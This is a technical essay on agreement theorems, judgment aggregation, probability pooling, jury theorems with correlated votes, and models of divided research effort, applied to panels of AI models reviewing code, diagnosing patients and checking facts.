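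The bound holds because large disagreements are informative. Suppose Alice announces an estimate p and Bob replies with q. Bob's reply draws on his own evidence and everything he can infer from p, so its expected squared error is lower than hers by exactly the average of (q − p)². If the gap exceeds ε with probability δ or more, the message removes at least δε² of expected squared error. That error starts at no more than 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

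Aaronson extended the result to N agents in a network. The agents exchange on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the largest number of links between any two agents.

Agents can agree after little communication partly because they don't have to be right. If they both ignored their evidence and always answered 1/2, they would agree without communicating at all. Getting the answer right can take far more communication. If Alice and Bob each hold n bits and want to approximate a randomly chosen function of all 2n bits, they generally need to exchange on the order of n bits.

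### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Even ideal Bayesians can agree without using all their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin out of the other's sight, then state the probability that the two coins show different sides. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to match it or not, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, because each would have said 1/2 however their own coin had landed. Their probabilities are now equal and common knowledge, and repeating them would change nothing. If they had told each other how their coins landed, both would have known the answer.

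The same thing can happen outside games of chance. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to Agree*, consider two firms that each know only whether they are profitable themselves. If profit and loss are equally likely for each firm, knowing its own result doesn't help either firm judge whether exactly one of them is profitable, although their combined accounts would settle it.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because small changes in the probabilities usually remove them. *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with two players who each roll a die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. With fair dice, both always say 1/6. With slightly uneven dice, a player's probability ranges from 16.4% to 17.0% depending on the roll, so announcing it reveals the roll. But if the players round to whole percentages, they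 will nearly always say 17%, and most of that information is lost.

A similar loss could affect a panel of AI models. Suppose one model reads a patient's blood tests and another reads the scans, and the disease shows only when the two are combined. If the models exchange only their probabilities, they could agree immediately on a figure that neither would give after seeing both sets of results. They can avoid this by exchanging the findings themselves. *We Can't Disagree Forever* recommends that people do the same, since they usually can't infer what someone has observed from her new credence of 70%.

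### Why the conditions often fail

Literal common knowledge is hard to achieve. If every email has a small chance of getting lost, no finite number of confirmations will create it. Liang presents a game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which, in equilibrium, both players stick to a safe action even after many emails confirming that another action would leave them both better off.

Agreement on probabilities is less fragile. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) describes a version of Aumann's theorem that replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". The agents' probabilities can then differ by at most 1 − p, or five percentage points if p is 0.95. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proves that agents who exchange probabilities still end up agreeing when there are frictions in the timing of their messages, although they never reach common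 knowledge in the traditional sense.

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, grants that the agents' probabilities are common knowledge but argues that Aumann's proof needs other things to be common knowledge too:

- which prior the agents share;
- that each of them revises it by Bayes' rule;
- that an agent who knows something also knows that she knows it;
- that they revise their probabilities only in response to truths.

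Lederman gives six examples in which the agents share a prior and meet the other three conditions, but one of these facts isn't common knowledge. In each example, they knowingly hold different probabilities. The usual argument for a common prior is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. Lederman points out that this supports only the claim that they share a prior, and gives no reason to think they know which one it is. He uses the examples to defend the uniqueness thesis, arguing that although scientists and jurors frequently still disagree after long discussion, this doesn't prove that their evidence permits more than one view.

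Agents might share a prior without knowing it. For example, two copies of a language model have identical weights, the numbers learned in training, but their prompts may not indicate that each is talking to a copy.

Critics have focused on the assumption of a common prior. Without one, two rational people can disagree more after hearing the same news. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a blog post, uses an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Mr. A and Mr. C are both 90% sure that a drug is safe. They then see a man on television claim that it is dangerous. Mr. A trusts the man and thinks there is only a 1% chance that he would call a safe drug dangerous. Mr. C considers him a troublemaker and puts that chance at 99%. By Bayes' rule, Mr. A's confidence that the drug is safe falls to about 8%, while Mr. C's stays at about 90%.

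The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that people can't simply appeal to different priors to justify a disagreement. In Aaronson's retelling, if a teacher or friend made two people's priors differ, then the two had the same prior before meeting that teacher or friend, and they really differ in experience. If the cause is traced back far enough, it might be their genes. But it is hard to be confident in an opinion if one would hold the opposite opinion with different genes. Aaronson adds that, for all anyone knows, a person's prior was switched with another baby's at birth.

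This thought experiment is close to literal for language models. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because they started from different random numbers. If that is the only reason one model assigns a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.5, the two are peers on the question, and averaging their figures makes sense. A developer who can afford to repeat the training with new random numbers can find out how much of the gap is due to chance.

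Priors can also be close without being identical. The game theorist Ziv Hellman introduced a measure of the distance between them, which Nayebi (2025) adopts in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. The distance is the smallest total adjustment that would make the agents' priors the same, so a distance of zero means a common prior exists.

Doubts about the other agent's rationality can also prevent agreement. In an example from *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, two people consult private devices that each report a coin toss correctly 99% of the time. One device shows heads and the other tails. If both people were certain that the other was rational, each would become 50% sure of heads. Suppose instead that the person who saw heads thinks there is a 20% chance that her partner is irrational and would say "tails" whatever his device showed. When he says "tails", she becomes about 93%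 sure that he is irrational, while the probability she gives to tails rises only from 1% to 4.6%. He can reason the same way about her.

This happens because two such accurate devices rarely conflict, so a malfunctioning partner is the more likely explanation. The conclusion still holds if irrational people answer at random: her suspicion rises to 86% and her doubt about her own answer to 8%. But if the devices are right only 70% of the time, conflicts are common, so her suspicion barely rises, from 20% to 23%, while her doubt about her own answer rises from 30% to 45%. Likewise, if two reliable AI models give different answers to an easy question, one has probably malfunctioned or misread the question, but on a hard question the conflict is a reason to trust both answers less.

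Ideal Bayesians also do far more computation than real agents can. With 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10,000 possible states of the world, and each needs a probability. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal Bayesians so well that a referee who saw their knowledge and conversation couldn't reliably tell the difference. The agents add random noise to their messages to hide small errors in their estimates. The time required doesn't grow with the number of facts, but it is exponential in 1/ε⁶, which is already a million when ε is 0.1. Aaronson acknowledges that the method isn't practical.

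### Agreement between a person and an AI model

A common prior is hard to verify, but calibration can be checked against outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a form of calibration can replace the common prior. In the paper's example, a doctor and a predictive model have different information about each patient. The model has learned from far more cases, but the doctor can see how the patient reacts to touch. For each patient in turn, the two alternate stating a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

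The condition is called conversation calibration. Take all the patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the model then replied 70% in a given round. If the model meets the condition, 70% of those patients turn out to have the disease. In symbols, for every round and every pair of probabilities v and v′,

Σ (v − y) = 0,

where the sum covers the patients for whom the model said v just after the doctor said v′, and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The doctor has to meet the same condition in her own rounds.

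An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior automatically meets this condition, but a system with no prior can meet it too. Collina and colleagues show how to efficiently convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets it, regardless of whom it talks to. Given enough patients, two calibrated parties agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds for all but a fraction δ of the patients. This matches Aaronson's bound without assuming that either party is an ideal Bayesian. For the patients on whom they agree, the final predictions are also more accurate than either party's initial ones, and longer conversations bring larger gains.

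In another version, the doctor and the model each name only the action they rate best, such as ordering a scan, without stating probabilities. They stop when each rates the other's choice nearly as good as its own. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, however many diagnoses are possible, whereas agreeing on a probability for each of d diagnoses can take up to d/(ε²δ) rounds. With 20 diagnoses and both ε and δ at 0.1, the limits are 100 rounds for the action and 20,000 for the probabilities. These are worst-case figures, though even 100 rounds is more than any doctor would tolerate. The difference between the limits suggests that a doctor and a model can often agree on what to do while still disagreeing about what the patient has.

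The protocol needs many similar cases with outcomes that both sides eventually see, so it can't resolve disputes over values. It also requires the doctor to be calibrated, and nobody can convert a doctor to meet that requirement the way Collina and colleagues convert a model. Calibration also doesn't solve the two-coin problem, because Alice and Bob are perfectly calibrated if they always say 1/2, and they agree at once without learning anything.

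Nayebi studies a harder problem, in which agents start with different priors and have only conversation to reconcile them. Suppose N agents must agree on M tasks, each with at most D possible states. Nayebi proves that they can do so after a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one task, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The D term, which Aaronson's bound lacks, reflects the extra communication needed when agents don't have a common prior. D can be enormous, since a task described by only 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128. However, the formula is an upper limit, and the agents may need less communication than this.

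Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no protocol can avoid the growing overhead when the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further slowdowns, exponential in the number of states, agents and tasks. Nayebi regards the agents in the main theorem as a best case because they are fully rational and want to cooperate. The paper concludes that aligning AI with everything people care about may be infeasible.

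The contrast with Collina and colleagues comes mostly from feedback. Their doctor and model keep learning how patients turned out, and can use those outcomes to correct their predictions without having to reconcile their prior beliefs. They also need to agree only about the patients they see, whereas Nayebi's agents must agree on every task and have no outcomes to learn from. For a system of many models, this is a reason to work on the disagreements that could change a decision and leave the rest unresolved.

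### Whether language models only seem to disagree

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models. The theorem concerns beliefs, and Konigsberg thinks language models have none. This would rule out even copies of one model, which have identical weights and can read each other's answers in full. A model may write that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned a probability of 0.7 to rain. It may also contradict itself when someone rephrases the question. Two copies with the same prompt also have the same information, whereas Aumann's agents disagree because each has evidence the other lacks.

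Konigsberg therefore calls conflicting answers from language models "pseudo-disagreement". On his account, a second model's different answer is evidence about the models but not about the world. He concludes that people shouldn't treat a model as an epistemic peer or agreement among models as confirmation.

Konigsberg has a good case that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the conflict may still be informative. Suppose two thermometers in the same room show 20 and 25 degrees. Neither has beliefs or private evidence, yet at least one must be off by 2.5 degrees or more. Someone who had looked only at the first should become less confident that the room is at 20 degrees after seeing the second. This reply requires only that thermometers track temperature, which Konigsberg himself points out they do without believing anything.

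The same reasoning applies to answers in words. Justin's two copy editors were each right 85% of the time, but only 50% of the time when they disagreed. If two models have the same record and the first answers that a drug is safe, a user should be 85% confident that it is. If the second then answers that it isn't, her confidence should fall to 50%. The disagreement is evidence about the world, because it changes her probability that the drug is safe. No matter how many mistakes the models share, one of them must be wrong when they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

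Konigsberg accepts that widely varying answers can indicate a difficult or ambiguous question, but he considers this a fact about how the question relates to the models' training. Yet someone who learns that a question is difficult for a model should also be less confident in its answer. How well disagreement among samples or panel members predicts mistakes is an empirical question, and later sections cover the evidence.

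His argument about private evidence is strongest for copies with identical prompts. A second sample contains no new facts about the patient, though it can show that the model's answer is unstable. The argument fails for panels whose members search different databases or read different files, because those members have private evidence in Aumann's sense.

Models with different training fall somewhere between these cases. Konigsberg says they differ in how they turn inputs into outputs, not in what they have observed. But if only one model's training data included reports of a drug's side effects, that model will respond differently to questions about the drug because of evidence the other never received. Medical school changes how a doctor responds to symptoms in much the same way.

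Konigsberg is more convincing when he warns about agreement. Models with similar training can share mistakes, just as thermometers from one faulty batch can all show the same wrong temperature. He also argues, fairly, that if a developer assigns two models to opposite sides of a judged debate, their disagreement is not evidence of anything, and the judge can learn only from their arguments.

The protocol of Collina and colleagues depends less on whether models have beliefs. Conversation calibration compares stated probabilities with outcomes, so developers can test whether a language model satisfies it without first deciding whether the model believes what it writes.

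## What is lost when several judgments are combined into one

When the members of a panel still disagree, the usual ways to reach a single answer are voting and averaging their judgments. Both discard information, and voting on several connected questions can produce answers that contradict each other even when each member's own answers are consistent.

### Three reviewers and one code change

Suppose three AI models review a change to a program. Each judges whether the code is correct and whether its tests are adequate. The company approves a change if both conditions hold and rejects it otherwise.

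| | Is the code correct? | Are the tests adequate? | Approve the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every model's answers follow the policy, but the majority answers break it, because they are yes on both conditions but no on the change. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 for courts, where judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether she is therefore liable.

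The contradiction arises because different members make up the two majorities. Models 1 and 2 think the code is correct, models 1 and 3 think the tests are adequate, and only model 1 thinks both. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do it if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, yet every condition has a two-to-one majority.

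*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) proves that separate majority votes on each question are guaranteed to obey the rules linking the questions exactly when those rules can be broken down into rules about two questions at a time, such as "if the change affects passwords, a human must review it". The votes obey a two-question rule because any two majorities share at least one member, whose own answers respect the rule. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the votes can break a rule that links three questions, such as the approval policy. Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, has the same structure.

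### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that judges two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and its denial. They ask for a rule that meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every combination of views that rational members could hold.
- **Anonymity:** It makes no difference which member holds which views.
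- **Systematicity:** The group's answer on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and the same pattern of votes produces the same answer for every claim.

The group's views must also be complete (it accepts each claim or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts any claim on the list that follows from others it has accepted). The theorem is that no rule meeting the three conditions always produces such views.

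The code review example proves this for three members. "The code is correct", "the tests are adequate" and "at least one condition fails" each have two votes, so by anonymity and systematicity the panel must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold. That implies the code is correct, which the panel did not accept. Changing the number of votes required doesn't help, because any threshold applies equally to all three claims.

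### Ways out and what they cost

One solution is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The panel then approves the change, although two of its three members would reject it. In the example of the employees, they end up buying a device that none of them wants. The procedure also requires agreement on which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. A reviewer might first judge that the change is unsafe to release and infer that the tests must have missed something.

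The panel can instead vote only on the conclusion and reject the change. Most members support that decision, but the panel can't give a reason for it. If the programmer asks what to fix, the majority answer is that neither the code nor the tests need fixing.

Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each model judges each premise correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent. When both premises are true, a vote on the premises approves the change 61.5% of the time and a vote on the conclusion 48.5%. When the tests are adequate but the code has a bug, the premise vote wrongly approves the change 16.9% of the time and the conclusion vote 11.4%. A company that fears bugs more than delays therefore has a reason to prefer the conclusion vote, even though it leaves the programmer without an explanation.

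A third option is to give every reviewer a veto. The panel accepts that the code is correct, or that the tests are adequate, only if all three models agree, and otherwise it assumes a defect. This keeps its answers consistent but violates systematicity, because one vote is enough to establish a defect while three are needed to rule one out. If each model independently objects to 10% of good changes, the panel blocks 27% of them. *Classification aggregation*, a 2026 paper on approximate versions of such theorems, notes that for questions linked in this way, vetoes held by a fixed set of members are the only consistent rules that treat each question separately and respect unanimous votes. For more tightly linked questions, such as a full ranking of three options, even shared vetoes can give inconsistent answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*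 describes a proof by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that only dictatorships remain, in which the group always adopts the views of one particular member.

Dictatorship is less objectionable for a panel of models than for a parliament because the models have no right to an equal say, but it ignores what the other members know. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which one member decides only when the votes conflict.

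Discussion can also remove the problem without making the members unanimous. If model 3 comes to agree with model 2 that the tests are inadequate, the majority answers become yes, no and no, which are consistent and match model 2's own. This works whenever an odd number of members can be ordered so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side and all those who answer no are on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every question. However, no procedure can guarantee that discussion will produce such an ordering, and members could reach it by conforming, without learning anything.

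Finally, the panel can decline to form a view on some questions. With three questions, it could endorse only claims that more than two-thirds of its members accept. Fewer than a third of members then reject each endorsed claim, so at least one member accepts all of them and they can't conflict. In the code review, no claim gets that much support, so the panel has no view. List and Pettit warn that a group that waits for such broad agreement will often be unable to act. Having no view still affects the software, because the change stays out of the program until someone approves it.

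*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measures this loss in panels of three AI judges that check facts. Each judge could rule for or against a claim, or report that the evidence conflicted. In 27 cases the panel ruled one way despite conflicting evidence. All three judges made that mistake in 14 of these cases, but in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. When the panel was allowed to rule only if no judge reported a conflict, it recognized 89% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on claims that the evidence did support or refute fell from 78% under the ordinary procedure to 67%.

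List and Pettit reject the remaining option, letting the group contradict itself, because contradictory judgments can't guide action. But a panel that only advises a human doesn't need a collective view. It can show her all three models' votes, so she can see that two models raised different objections and check both.

### Averaging probabilities

Contradictions of this kind disappear if the panel averages probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average,

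P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights add up to 1. If a yes counts as probability 1 and a no as 0, equal weights in the code review give 2/3 that the code is correct, 2/3 that the tests are adequate, and 1/3 that both conditions hold. These figures fit together. The dilemma returns only when someone rounds each of them to a yes or a no. Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, connect it to an older puzzle about rounding: each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, but someone who concludes that each one will lose must also conclude that none will win.

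The same problem can arise even with probabilities, if they are coarse. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reports that if opinions are limited to the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then under certain conditions the only rules that treat each event separately and preserve unanimous opinions are dictatorships. A panel whose members give their confidence as a whole number out of ten should therefore keep the unrounded average.

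Linear pooling has two attractive properties. If all members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them. And the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, so nobody can change it by adding other questions to the list. When there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pooling is the only method with both properties. A drawback is that each member needs the same weight on every question. If a developer gives one model more weight on security and another more on testing, the resulting probabilities may not add up.

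Linear pooling can also make events look related when every member considers them independent. Suppose two models both treat the correctness of the code and the adequacy of the tests as independent. One gives each a probability of 0.9, and therefore gives 0.81 to both being true. The other gives each 0.1, and therefore gives 0.01 to both. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.41 for both, although independence would require 0.25 for both. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops an alternative that pools the basic events first and uses the results to constrain the rest, which is the counterpart of voting on the premises. If independence is assumed, this method gives 0.25. But 0.41 isn't necessarily a mistake, because if one model is the better reviewer, whichever is right about the code is probably also right about the tests.

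Another weakness of averaging is that the result depends on whether it happens before or after the models update on new evidence. Suppose two models have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 that a change is safe, and the change then passes a check that safe changes pass four times as often as unsafe ones. If the models average first, they get 0.5, and the check raises this to 0.8. If they update first, they move to 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72.

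Geometric pooling avoids this. It raises each member's probability for each possible state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results for each state, and rescales them to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question and two equally weighted members, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the members' odds. The example gives 0.8 in either order. If the members agree on every probability, the group keeps those probabilities, but if they agree only on the probability of one event, the group's figure for it can differ. Suppose two models each give a 50% probability that a bug in the code caused a failure. They divide the rest between the tests and the server, one 40–10 and the other 10–40. Geometric pooling gives 56% to the code, because the models disagree about the alternatives. It would have given 50% if the only options had been "code" and "something else". A single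 member can also veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero, so Dietrich and List apply the method only to members that rule nothing out.

### What the members know separately

Linear and geometric pooling can both fail when the members agree. Suppose two models start from a prior of 0.5 that a drug is safe. They read different studies, whose results are independent of each other given whether the drug is safe, and each arrives at 0.8. Both methods return 0.8. But each model moved from even odds to odds of 4 to 1, so each study favors safety by a factor of four. Together the studies favor it by a factor of 16, which gives a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

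Dietrich and List call the method that gets this right multiplicative pooling. For two members and a yes-or-no question it is

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂) / prior odds.

Dividing by the prior odds prevents the group from counting the prior twice. If the prior had been 0.8, neither model's evidence would have changed its credence, and the formula would return 0.8. If the prior had been 0.2, strong evidence would have raised each model's credence to 0.8, and the combined probability would be about 0.98.

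The right answer depends on how much the evidence overlaps, as it did with Abigail and Benjamin's coin flips. If the models are copies that have read the same study, 0.8 is sensible, and reaching 0.94 would mean counting the study twice. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when all the evidence is shared and multiplicative pooling when it is all private. They defend linear pooling as a fair way to represent the members' opinions, but not as a good way to use their evidence. When evidence partly overlaps, as it often will for models that search the same internet, none of the three methods is right.

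### Condorcet's theorem in numbers

Overlap also determines how much a majority vote improves accuracy. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time (all five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and exactly three 30.9%). With nine voters the figure is 90%, and by Condorcet's jury theorem it approaches 100% as the panel grows.

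The theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If a model that is right 90% of the time joins two that are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the best model should decide alone. Weighted voting can solve this, because the correct weights let the best model outvote the other two. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that a weighted majority vote with accurate weights is the best possible rule if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer.

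Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that secret ballots don't make votes independent, because voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading witness. Suppose the evidence is helpful on five questions out of six, and each model is right 80% of the time on those, but on the sixth the evidence is misleading and each model is right only 20% of the time. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right about 79% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their errors were independent. Adding more models can never raise this above five in six, or 83%, because a larger panel follows the evidence more reliably even when it is misleading.

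The theorem also needs a correct answer to converge on, which a dispute over values may not have.

### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If n voters' errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, then

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula gives n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. It comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors of equal size divides their variance by n, but correlated errors partly move together, so averaging them reduces the variance less. The formula gives the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance. With ρ at 0.4, nine models count as about 2.1 independent votes, and adding more models can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports about 2.2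 for an actual panel of nine. A later section covers such measurements.

The formula measures the variance of an average and doesn't directly predict how often a majority is right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that it applies to raw error rates only if the voters' errors are equally variable. Two panels with the same ρ can have very different majority accuracy. In the example with misleading evidence, ρ is about 0.24, and the majority can't be right more than 83% of the time. Suppose instead that models with the same 70% accuracy all copy one answer on 24% of questions and err independently on the rest. Their ρ is also 0.24, but the majority of a very large panel would be right about 93% of the time.

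Better voting rules can recover some of the loss. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed two rules that account for correlations between models, and both consistently beat plain majority voting on standard benchmarks and a health-care dataset. Two older methods that Kohli tested did less well, closing at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. A rule that gives less weight to models that duplicate each other still can't supply evidence that none of them has.

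### Error and spread

For averaged probabilities there is an exact account of what disagreement contributes. Let p̄ be the average of n forecasts p₁ to pₙ, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 from their mean of 0.7, so the spread is 0.04. The squared error of the mean is 0.09, which is 0.13 − 0.04.

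Since the spread can't be negative, the error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the members' average error, although it can be larger than the best member's, as it is here. More spread isn't always better, because an absurd forecast usually increases the average error by more than it increases the spread.

If both models move to 0.7 before the panel averages their forecasts, the average error falls to 0.09 and the spread falls to zero, but the pooled forecast is only as accurate as before. Discussion that only pulls the members towards their average therefore does not improve the pooled forecast, and it hides their disagreement. Discussion improves the forecast only if it reduces the members' average error by more than it reduces their spread.

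Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, choosing among five models and using each up to three times. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Without it, the best team scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models could replace them. The sample is small, and Aitchison and colleagues treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact figures.

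Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) caution in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the identity for ensembles it doesn't cover. It holds when forecasts are combined by a plain average and scored by squared error. Similar results exist for some other measures of error, each with its own way of combining forecasts, but majority votes have no such guarantee. Disagreement among three models helps when two are right, because the vote corrects the third, but when two are wrong, the vote overrules the only correct answer and the panel does worse than its average member.

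### Why an agent needs consistent commitments

Despite these losses, a single decision is still needed. Suppose three models jointly control an agent that maintains a company's software, and they vote separately on whether to move customer records to a new format, keep an old reporting tool, and write a converter. The company needs the converter only if it both moves the records and keeps the tool. Model 1 favors all three steps. Model 2 would move the records and retire the tool, and model 3 would keep both the tool and the old format, so both vote against the converter. Each model's plan would work. But the majority votes to move the records, keep the tool and not write the converter, so the company's reports stop working.

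List and Pettit describe the same danger for a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defense spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A group can stay consistent by letting earlier decisions constrain later ones, but then the outcome depends on the order of the decisions. If the three models vote on the records and the tool first, they have to write the converter, but if they first reject the converter and then vote to move the records, they have to give up the tool. An agent that carries out long tasks needs a rule like this, even if the order is partly arbitrary, because a workable plan that most members consider second best is better than a combination that fails.

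Consistency also matters because someone has to answer for the decision. List and Pettit observe that groups must justify themselves to members and outsiders, and so need judgments that follow from principles they can state. If an approved code change disables a payment system, customers will want to know who allowed it and why. An engineer who signed off on the panel's recommendation can defend it more easily if the panel's stated reasons support it than if the panel took a separate majority vote on each question and the results conflict.

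A group can act on one view without every member believing it. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which the members adopt as their own opinion, from a compromise, which they use only when they act for the group. A panel that approves the code change as a compromise can keep model 2's objection to the tests on file, and the engineer can start with that objection if something breaks.

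## Formal arguments for keeping several hypotheses open

A panel can settle on one action and still keep open the hypotheses it didn't act on, and two areas of theory give reasons to do so. Philosophers of science have modeled research communities that agree too early and stop looking for the right answer. Decision theory shows how an unlikely hypothesis can change which action is best, or what is worth finding out before acting.

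### Dividing the work

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes an imaginary day in 1787 when the evidence favors the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch sides soon afterwards. Each of them has followed the evidence, but no one ever works on the less favored theory, even though it is nearly as likely to be true.

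Kitcher makes the problem precise with a group of N chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, and at most one of them will succeed. If n chemists use a method, it succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. Each new worker adds less than the one before, so at some point the next chemist is more useful on the less promising method. The best number to put on the better method is

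n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the methods have p = 0.5 and p = 0.3, and k is 0.2. If everyone uses the better method, the group succeeds 49.1% of the time. If 11 use the better method and 9 use the other, the group succeeds 69.5% of the time.

Chemists who each choose the more promising method will never reach this division, but Kitcher shows that selfish ones may come close. If a prize goes to someone who used the successful method, and all its users have an equal chance of winning, then crowding makes the better method less attractive. Here the chemists would split 14 to six, and the group would succeed 67.9% of the time. But dividing the work isn't always best. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until many people work on them. If the methods need the whole workforce to reach their potential, everyone should use the better one.

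### Zollman's network model

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studies researchers who have to find out. They compare an old medical treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, with a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Each researcher starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better.
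2. She tests whichever treatment she thinks is better. Only tests of the new one provide evidence about which is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbors in the network, and updates her credence by Bayes' rule.
4. The group repeats this until everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

In Zollman's example, four researchers, A, B, C and D, have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better, so only C and D test it. The treatment is better, but both get disappointing results, each of which had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four hear both results, their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again and the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results was 16%. If D hadn't heard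 about C's result, her credence would have been about 0.56, and she would have run more tests.

Zollman compared a ring, where each researcher sees only two neighbors' results, with a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. Across 10,000 runs for each group size, the complete network settled much faster but more often settled on the worse treatment. Among all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable. In a complete network, a series of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched treatments in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one.

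### How far the effect reaches

Zollman made the researchers' problem very hard. The old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. With rates this close, the new treatment looks worse than the old one in about 46% of 1,000-trial batches.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. They found that the ring's advantage in reliability, which they call the Zollman effect, was largest for small groups, small batches of data and nearly equal treatments. With ten researchers, it shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%, where only about 5% of batches are misleading. The effect was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates,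 the complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

Rosenstock and colleagues also question the remedy because it withholds data from researchers just when good data are scarce. They think it is better to share all the data and have some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse, or to require more evidence before anyone abandons an option.

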